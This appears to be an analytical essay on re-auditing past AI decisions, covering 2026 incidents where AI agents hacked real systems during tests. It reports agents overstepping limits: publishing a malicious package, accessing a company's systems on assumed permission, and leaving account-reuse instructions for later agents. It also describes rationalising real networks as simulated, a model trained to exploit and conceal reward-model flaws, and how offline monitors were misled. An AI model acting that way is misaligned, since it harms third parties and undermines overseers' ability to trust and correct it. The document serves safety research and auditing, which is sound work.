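The 8% depends partly on how many times the institute ran each model. The 21% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports, is more informative, but it applies to one hacking challenge with the usual safeguards off. Some of the prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Misconduct in one run may therefore have made misconduct in later runs more likely.

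A search that finds no incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs it covered. In a post about attacks on its own computers, METR (2026) said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR did not say how many runs it had scanned or how many had internet access, but it promised a fuller update. Finding no incidents in 50,000 suitable runs would be much more reassuring than finding none in 50.

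METR wants outside investigators to be able to measure how common a behaviour is. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for them to be allowed to run classifiers, which are models instructed to look for a particular behaviour, over a developer's training data. Anthropic did something similar itself when it looked for training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. It sampled episodes from different families of tasks, had a model grade them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family.

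By this method, about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained the behaviour. In the computer and website tasks where it was concentrated, the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. Anthropic could not check all of its graders' verdicts by hand, and it warns that absolute rates from a single grader deserve more caution than comparisons. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 5,000, those errors would account for most of the 0.025%.

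## Re-examining past models with interpretability tools

A search of old transcripts can find a break-in without explaining why the model did it, and the right response depends on the reason. If the model was confused about where it was, clearer instructions and a properly sealed test environment may be enough. If it knew, or avoided finding out, it may misbehave again in a setting that nobody has thought to seal. The model's written reasoning is the most obvious evidence of why it acted, though a model may leave things out or argue its way to a convenient conclusion. Interpretability tools can provide further evidence about the same run, even if they were developed after it.

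### Replaying a stored run

An investigator can recompute a past model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, by running a stored transcript through the preserved weights. The investigator can then read the activations at any token, such as the last one before an attack, with whatever tools now exist. The model can't have adapted its behaviour to evade a tool invented after the transcript was recorded.

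Some tools must first be fitted to the old model. For example, the main tool Anthropic used on its 2026 break-ins requires training two more copies of the model under study. For Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, the longest stage of that training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

Re-examining a past model with interpretability tools requires its weights. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

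### Natural language autoencoders and the template lens

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. One copy of the model receives a single activation and writes a description of it. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The researchers score the result like this:

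share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Their NLAs reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score highly without being true or even readable. To keep descriptions readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model and penalised the describing copy for drifting too far from ordinary language.

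The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the user had mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

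An NLA's main weakness is confabulation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to a rhyme about a rabbit, its description quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but can't check a claim about the model's private beliefs the same way. The researchers found that descriptions were more often right about general themes than about details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so they read the descriptions for repeated themes. But these findings come from claims about the text and may not hold for claims about beliefs.

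NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript would need five million tokens of description. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. The Claude break-ins each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine.

The template lens, or T-lens, is simpler. To look for doubt, a researcher collects many passages in which the next word is "perhaps" and averages the activations just before it. The lens then measures how closely an activation from the run resembles that average. A high score suggests that the model represented something like doubt even if it wrote a confident sentence. But a score for a single word doesn't show what the doubt was about.

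### Anthropic's change of verdict

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure for two main reasons. First, it had told Claude in its prompts there was no internet access, so the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulations. Second, the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack once it recognised that the company was real. Both reasons depended on why the models had acted as they did, which Anthropic had not yet tested.

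Much of the evidence against Mythos 5 was already known. According to the July account, the model had called publishing its malicious package "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. For its September assessment, Anthropic reread the model's reasoning and found five places where the model saw signs of a real network and concluded that its next step would work whether or not the network was real. The model was not weighing a harmful action in any of them. Still, it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which would be an unusual need in a simulated exercise.

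To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all, the investigators showed fresh copies of it the tool outputs from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. It had described the outputs as simulated in 72% and ignored the question in 27%. (Three cases are 1% of roughly 300 actions, so the comparison apparently covered only part of a run of 1,881.)

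Anthropic attributes the gap to bias, which is probably right but not the whole explanation. The fresh copies had to answer the question, while the original model could ignore it. The fresh copies also had not seen the prompt that denied internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. The original model should have given that reason less weight as it encountered more real websites, certificates and security scanners, but its written reasoning shows little sign that it did.

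The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the software replaced the long record of the run with a summary. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally, but 27% of the time when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not see.

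Each answer is a new response to a new question, not a memory of what the model thought at the time, and rewording the question changed the results. The contradictions are still informative. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

### Rerunning the decisions with altered evidence

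Resampling tests whether a stated belief affected what the model did. The investigators cut the transcript just before a decision, changed what the model had seen, and let the model continue from that point many times. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have reduced the attacks.

When the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real network made it write that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%. It carried on with the upload in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, "not an emulated service", stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

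Another experiment suggests that the model was partly just continuing what it had started. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between.

For the internal research model, resampling undermined one of the July arguments. Anthropic restarted the model at the point where it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, so it may have done so originally by luck. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would do so within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same reasoning carried over from one action to the next, it might never back off.

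Claude Opus 4.7 differed because it had already identified its target as real but assumed that it had permission. Adding a domain registration record that showed a years-old business hardly changed how often it accessed the company's system (67% of reruns, compared with 69% before). A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The reruns showed that the model had been reckless about permission, without anyone having to read its activations.

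The comparisons between versions of the same transcript are more reliable than the absolute rates from resampling, because each rerun began with the misconduct already in the transcript and, in the longer reruns, another Claude model invented the replies from websites and servers.

### What the activations added

Where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the T-lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model had written that the environment was simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that it was real. One description called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated" while the model assumed it was part of the simulation.

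Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. The T-lens figure came with a control, but the 19% did not. Runs in an environment that was actually simulated would have provided one. The word "real" may also have come from the NLA's own inference. The describing half of an NLA starts as a copy of the model under study, and copies of Mythos 5 readily recognised the tool outputs as real, so the NLA may have reached the same conclusion from traces of the output in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA could infer more than an activation contains, though they think this is less likely than with a follow-up question because the NLA sees only one activation at a time.

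In 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. Anthropic notes that this may be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and "building a justification" may describe that text.

For the internal research model, the NLA gave the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. The investigators found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is a weak control if the second group consisted of the 15 answers left over from the same question, because there would then be a 48% chance of finding no signal even if it were equally common in both groups.

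Anthropic placed the most trust in the written reasoning and the follow-up answers because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Only those two methods depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly. Resampling avoids that dependence and seems to provide the strongest evidence for the new verdict, because it showed Mythos 5 continuing after acknowledging that the target might be real. The activation readings supported the same conclusion, but Anthropic could have reached its September verdict without them.

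### Tests on planted objectives

Nobody has an independent record of what Mythos 5 believed, so the incident can't show whether the NLA was right. Researchers therefore test such tools on models in which they have planted an objective.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal why. The model also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

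Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. One researcher on the fastest team found the objective in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into components that people can label. But an ordinary search of the training data with the same query found the incriminating documents equally well. The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from a suspicious omelette recipe. A text search returned more recipes, whereas the tool revealed components related to flaws in reward models.

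Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI auditors without its training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one. Even with an NLA, auditors failed in about six of every seven attempts, although the motive was certainly there. An NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint described the motive, while one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. Someone examining an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read.

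Since this model always has a hidden objective, the exercise can't measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent model. Some researchers have proposed a harder test with two models that take the same harmful action, one knowingly and the other by mistake, where a good method should incriminate only the first.

A planted objective may also be unusually easy to find. The invented documents described the flaws in plain English, so the model learned the idea in words that an NLA could repeat. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictitious Oxford study from the documents. An objective that emerged from millions of rewarded actions might have no such description, and no small set of documents would explain it. It might not be a single objective. Anthropic searched for the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found only a mixture of weak influences, including a tendency to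 continue whatever the model had begun and the removal of some training exercises that taught models to accept failure.

Another way to validate a tool is to change something that should affect a natural belief and check whether the tool's readings change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested. This suspicion matters for old release decisions because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, and in every evaluation the NLA detected suspicion as often as before or less often. It detected suspicion on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems but in less than 1% of ordinary chats, though the researchers warn that such figures are useful only for comparison.

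The NLA also missed suspicions that the model had put in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A re-audit that finds no suspicion in a few dozen activations is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

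### The state of the tools in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, it announced that it had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason is that investigations like the one into the break-ins often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

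Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with how little weight they were given in September. They seem most useful for suggesting an explanation that someone can test in another way, as with the Russian replies.

Investigators may soon have to rely more on interpretability tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, stored transcripts of newer models will contain less of the written reasoning that Anthropic's reassessment mainly relied on.

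## When the newer tool is wrong

Anthropic's September verdict on the Claude break-ins replaced its July verdict, and METR's investigation may yet replace the September one. Both an original audit and a re-audit can be wrong. When their verdicts are opposite, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

Suppose a reviewer's yes-or-no verdicts were right 90% of the time, a new tool is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 of 1,000 cases. The tool is right in 95 of these and the reviewer in 45, so a company that reversed every disputed verdict would turn 45 correct decisions into wrong ones. If the tool is right only 80% of the time on this kind of decision, they will disagree on 260 cases, and the reviewer was right in 180 of them.

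### Mistakes that both judges make

A re-audit of approvals depends on how often the new tool misses a fault that the first judge also missed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

share both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each checker accepts, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose an old monitor approved 100 of 1,000 faulty outputs and a new one would approve 50 of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, the new monitor would miss five of the 100 that the old one approved. At a correlation of 0.28, the average the study measured for one type of probe, it would miss 23.

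Correlations between language models are often higher than that. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were counted as wrong because they differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Those people often disagreed among themselves, so some of the 29 may be defensible. The panel also included old models such as GPT-4o.

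Voting can discard a correct answer that one model has found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Using a checker from another developer seems to help less than expected. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the average correlation fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for those in different families. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. These probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so they would often have been wrong together by chance. With more accurate checkers, correlation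 accounts for more of the overlap. In the example of the two monitors, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the missed faults from 29 to 22, so using a different developer's checker may help more there than the study's results would suggest.

Models from different developers also don't necessarily make independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

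The least independent checker is probably a successor trained on the original monitor's decisions. Suppose a monitor always approves code that switches off a security check, as long as the code passes its tests. The developer adds the approved code to the training data for its next model, which learns that such code is acceptable. When the developer uses that model to recheck the old approvals, it approves them again. Consistent mistakes are the easiest to learn, so the successor tends to repeat the errors that are most important for a re-audit to find.

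*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides some evidence of this inheritance. In one experiment, a model trained on a judge's output wrote answers that were used to train a new student model. The judge still favoured that student, by an average of 19.3% on a measure where zero means no favouritism. The figure was 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the training answers were merely different models from the same series. In a re-audit, the descendant judges the ancestor's verdicts instead, but the shared preferences should have much the same effect.

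Checkers can reveal some shared mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* showed each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake, because one of the claims is false. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted, depending on the dataset. The test can't expose a shared mistake when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

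The researchers also trained a classifier to rank the claims that two probes had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in the top tenth of the ranking were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The ranking was much less accurate on unfamiliar datasets, so an auditor who uses it to choose claims to check should also choose some at random.

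### Ability that varies with the task

A tool that is stronger than the first judge in general can still be worse at the decisions under review. Claude Fable 5 had the best score on TASTE, a test of judgment on AI safety proposals, at 60%. Baig and colleagues report that almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so most of the results could have come from guessing.

Fable 5's ability also varied within the test. It matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it matched the experts on only about four of the other 18, which looks more like a consistent mistake than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

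The human labels are less reliable than the 77% agreement figure suggests. The researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. Before the discussion, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences they felt strongly about. Agreement reached 77% only when the team kept just the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

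The models had no such discussion. In replies on the forum LessWrong, Baig and colleagues accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The 53% is more worrying for a re-audit. If one researcher approved a proposal alone, a second researcher working alone would have only about an even chance of agreeing, so a disagreement would be weak evidence of who was right.

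The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using expert judgments as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified 5.4% of the unsound proposals and 100% of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. A re-audit of past approvals with the ordinary prompt would have found almost nothing wrong, while one with the aggressive prompt would have flagged many approvals as wrong, some of them mistakenly.

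### Testing the checker with planted errors

The best way to deal with a checker's uneven ability is to test it on the kind of decision it will review, using cases with known answers. An auditor plants errors among the real cases without telling the checker which they are, then counts how many it catches. The same test works for people, who need it because they usually make the final ruling on what a model flags.

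In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored the videos alone. They then saw an AI judge's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI scores with wrong ones, each at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale.

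The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They noticed undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

If a new tool rechecked 1,000 old decisions and got 100 wrong, experts with these rates would object to 44 of its mistakes and 90 of its 900 correct verdicts. They would miss the other 56 mistakes, and about two-thirds of their objections would be unfounded. The experts also did not always act on the mistakes they noticed. They changed their own score 21% of the time when the AI's score was a planted error, only slightly more often than when it was correct (17%).

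The 44% may be optimistic for real errors. The researchers had warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, and had kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself. One of the videos already contained a harder kind of error. It placed DNA copying in the first stage of cell division, but cells copy their DNA before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, while the AI judge flagged it. People share mistakes too, and an auditor who plants only easily verified errors will not discover that.

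### Transcripts that persuade the monitor

A transcript contains the model's account of what it was doing, and a checker may believe it. That is why Anthropic's offline monitors, which read the reasoning from finished runs, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, although they would have caught the other break-ins. The model had explained away much of the evidence that the internet was real. For instance, when real security scanners installed its malicious package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

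Other safeguards did better than the offline monitors. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A classifier can probably recognise an attack whatever the model believes about its target. The offline monitors looked for sabotage and extreme recklessness, which are harder to judge without deciding whether the target is real.

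The best remedy is to have the monitor judge the model's actions and their results before it reads the model's reasoning. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the tool outputs as real when they saw them one at a time, so the evidence was clear enough without the reasoning. The monitor could record one verdict before reading the reasoning and another after. Staff would review any run that looked more innocent in the second verdict.

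This method would probably raise more false alarms, because a good simulation may also look real when its outputs are checked one at a time. A developer would have to test it on runs it knows were simulated. The monitor also should not ignore the reasoning altogether, because that is where Mythos 5 wrote that uploading its package to the real internet would be wrong.

### Hindsight and changed standards

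Someone who knows how a case turned out finds it hard to judge what was foreseeable. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that one outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who were told no outcome, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

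Knowing the outcome also affects how reviewers judge the quality of work. In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthesiologists to assess the care in 21 cases of patient injury. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Reviewers can make the same mistake in a re-audit when they judge whether an old verdict was reasonable. If they know that a closed alert was a real break-in, they will probably find the warning signs more obvious than they were.

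Experts can also read the same evidence differently when they know that an earlier verdict is in doubt. In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers said these were the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but told the examiners to ignore this and judge only the prints. Three now decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. If the original matches were right, the suggestion of an error led most of these experts to reverse a correct decision, though five examiners are too few to show how common this is.

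Blind review is the best protection. The reviewer should not know the old verdict, the outcome or why someone chose the case, and should see sound decisions mixed in with suspect ones. When the reviewer needs the rest of the file, forensic scientists recommend revealing it in stages and recording a conclusion at each stage, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking.

The teaching-video study shows why it helps to record a blind verdict first. After the experts saw the AI's scores, their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. But the researcher who had set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own blind scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. The experts also agreed more after seeing its scores, which could have happened even if the AI had misled them all in the same way. Without the blind scores, Dong and colleagues could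 not have separated these effects.

A language model is harder to keep blind to the outcome, because its training data may include it. For example, Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and its verdict on the run. A future model that flags that run may do so because the verdict was in its training data, so the flag would be poor evidence that it can find similar incidents.

A newer judge may also apply rules that did not exist at the time, as the FBI's hair reviewers did when they applied limits agreed in 2012 to much older testimony. Suppose a company told its raters in 2022 to prefer cautious replies, and a 2026 model trained to avoid needless refusals now rechecks their labels. It will report many errors by raters who followed their instructions. The company should have the model judge each label twice, once with the 2022 instructions and once with the new ones. If a label fails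 only under the new instructions, the rater did not make a mistake, though the company may still want to change the label.

### Physical and formal checks

A DNA test avoids most of these problems because it measures the lengths of short repeated sequences at fixed points in the genome. Marvin Anderson's accuser saw a set of photographs with only one in colour, which could have influenced her choice but not the lengths of those sequences. A laboratory error would have had a different cause from her mistake, so there was little reason to expect both.

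The measurement has that independence, but a person may still have to interpret the result. In a Georgia rape case, the state's analysts, who knew details of the case, concluded from a mixed DNA sample that they could not exclude one of the suspects. In 2011, Dror and Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who did not know those details. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the data inconclusive, and only one agreed with the state. A laboratory can also contaminate a sample or swap two tubes.

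Auditors can check some AI decisions in a similar way. They can look up the articles a chatbot cited, or run a program on inputs its author never saw. In the Mythos 5 case, records from the public software repository could show that the package had really been published, whatever the model wrote about a simulation. A proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a mathematical answer, although someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

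An auditor can't use this kind of measurement to settle which of two research proposals is better, or whether a reply was too cautious. For those decisions, the auditor can combine judges that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as a specialist working blind and a model that had no part in the original decision. If the judges disagree, the auditor should record the result as indeterminate and keep the old verdict instead of assuming the newer judge is right.

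## Calculating a past error rate

Roman and colleagues studied 422 Virginia convictions for sexual assault from 1973 to 1987. In 33 of them, DNA testing excluded the convicted person in a way that supported exoneration. The error rate is 8% when calculated over all 422 convictions, or 15% over only the 227 with a determinate result.

The rate is 8% if the other 195 convictions, where the test gave no determinate result, are counted as correct, and 15% if they are left out. Roman and colleagues called every way of calculating a rate from their data "unsatisfactory". They did not try to calculate one for killings without a sexual assault, because only 23 of those 293 convictions had a determinate result.

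Other choices of denominator have been more misleading. In a 2006 opinion, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia cited a rate of 0.027% for wrongful felony convictions. Roman and colleagues explain that this figure was calculated by multiplying 340 known wrongful convictions by ten and dividing by all felony convictions of the period. About 95% of the known cases were sexual assaults or murders, which are a small part of all felonies, and nobody had rechecked most of the convictions in the denominator.

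### The 2017 estimate for Virginia

Walsh and colleagues went back to the Virginia cases with court files and looked for facts that could explain why a guilty person's DNA was absent. In one rape case, a co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both men took part. The convicted man had confessed to attempted rape, and a urologist had testified that he might have been impotent at the time. Given these facts, the absence of his DNA no longer suggested that he was innocent, so the team stopped counting the case as support for exoneration.

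The text of their study gives 14 such changes, but this is probably a mistake. Its table implies 12, because the number of convictions in the category falls from 43 to 31. The team found court files for 31 of the convictions that the 2012 study had put in this category, and 19 of those stayed there, which also gives 12 changes.

After these changes, 231 sexual assault convictions had a determinate result, and 29 of those results (12.6%) supported exoneration. The team then weighted the results to represent all 430 sexual assault convictions in the revised dataset, which lowered the rate to 11.6%.

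Weighting makes the determinate cases stand in for the indeterminate ones. The laboratory was more likely to get a determinate result if the case was less than 40 years old and if the most serious conviction was for rape or sexual assault rather than murder. Suppose 200 of 300 rape convictions had determinate results, and 26 of those looked wrongful. Suppose also that 25 of 100 murder convictions had determinate results, and two of those looked wrongful. Pooling the results gives 28 of 225, or 12.4%. But each determinate rape case stands for 1.5 convictions and each determinate murder case for four, so the weighted count is 26 × 1.5 + 2 × 4 = 47 out of 400, or 11.8%. Walsh (2021) archived the data with the real weights in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987*, so others can repeat the calculation.

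Weighting corrects only for the differences it includes. If a man was convicted of a rape that never happened, there may have been no semen to find, and his case would be indeterminate whatever its age. The laboratory could also compare evidence with profiles in a database, which may have made results easier to get for men who were convicted again later, and those men may have been less likely to be innocent.

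Walsh and colleagues added five earlier exonerations to the dataset. These cases belong in the sample, but the team could find them because they had ended in exoneration. The team saw no sign of earlier tests that had confirmed guilt, though such tests would have attracted less attention. If all five cases involved a sexual assault, leaving them out would give a rate of 24 of 226, or 10.6%.

The 11.6% estimate could be too high or too low. The researchers say it may be an upper bound, because some of the 29 convictions could still be correct. But they overlook that some of the indeterminate convictions may have been wrongful, and so may some in which the DNA matched, for instance if the man and the accuser had had consensual sex.

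### Bounds on the indeterminate cases

The safest way to handle the indeterminate cases is to calculate the rate twice, once with all of them correct and once with all of them wrong. In Virginia, 199 of the 430 convictions were indeterminate:

lowest possible rate = 29 ÷ 430 = 6.7%

highest possible rate = (29 + 199) ÷ 430 = 53%

It would be absurd to believe the 53% figure, but the DNA results alone can't rule it out. The gap between the two bounds always equals the share of indeterminate cases, here 46 percentage points. Chance adds much less uncertainty. With 29 cases out of 231, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 17%.

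If the bounds are too wide to be useful, a reader can narrow them by stating an assumption. For example, if the indeterminate convictions were wrongful at between half and twice the rate of the determinate ones, the rate for all 430 lies between 9.6% and 18.4%. Stating the assumption is better than hiding it in the choice of denominator, because people can then dispute it.

The medical benchmark that Ye and colleagues rechecked has much narrower bounds, because Gemini left only 160 of the 1,047 labels undecided. If Gemini was right about every label it settled, between 27.3% and 42.6% of the labels were wrong. But physicians' checks found that Gemini was sometimes wrong, and the bounds don't account for its errors.

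### Sampling flagged and unflagged decisions

In most AI re-audits, the new tool gives a verdict on every decision, but some of the verdicts are wrong and people can check only a small share of them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 past approvals, and a new tool flags 600 of them. Experts adjudicate a random 200 of the flagged approvals and find that 100 were wrong. They also adjudicate a random 400 of the 9,400 unflagged ones and find four wrong. This is the same mixed design as in the ImageNet example, and statisticians call it two-stage sampling. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size gives:

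error rate = 0.06 × 0.5 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 3.9%

That makes about 394 wrong approvals, 300 in the flagged group and 94 in the unflagged group. The tool's sensitivity is therefore about 76%, and its specificity about 97%.

The uncertainty comes from the two samples. For each group, the standard error is the group's share of all decisions multiplied by √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the error rate found and n the number checked:

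flagged: 0.06 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.21 percentage points

unflagged: 0.94 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 400) = 0.47 percentage points

Together they give √(0.21² + 0.47²) = 0.51 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of roughly 2.9% to 4.9%.

The unflagged sample accounts for 83% of the variance, although it represents only a quarter of the errors. Each checked approval stands for 23.5 approvals in the unflagged group but only three in the flagged group. One more error among the 400 unflagged approvals checked would therefore raise the estimate by 0.24 points, compared with 0.03 for one more among the 200 flagged ones. Another 200 checks would reduce the margin from 1.01 points to 0.86 if the experts checked unflagged approvals, but only to 0.96 if they checked flagged ones.

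The experts must read hundreds of approvals that nobody suspects, nearly all of which will be fine. Four errors are too few for the simple formula to be reliable. An exact calculation puts the error rate among unflagged approvals between 0.3% and 2.5%.

Sorting with the tool still saves a lot of work. If the experts had checked 600 approvals at random from the whole set, the margin would have been 1.6 points, and they would have needed about 1,400 checks to match the two-stage result.

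A company can also use the tool's score to set each decision's chance of being sampled, instead of dividing decisions into two groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest samples posts this way every day to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. A post's chance of entering the sample rises with its views and its risk score. The calculation then divides by that chance, so a post that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts for a tenth as much. Samples drawn using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn using views alone.

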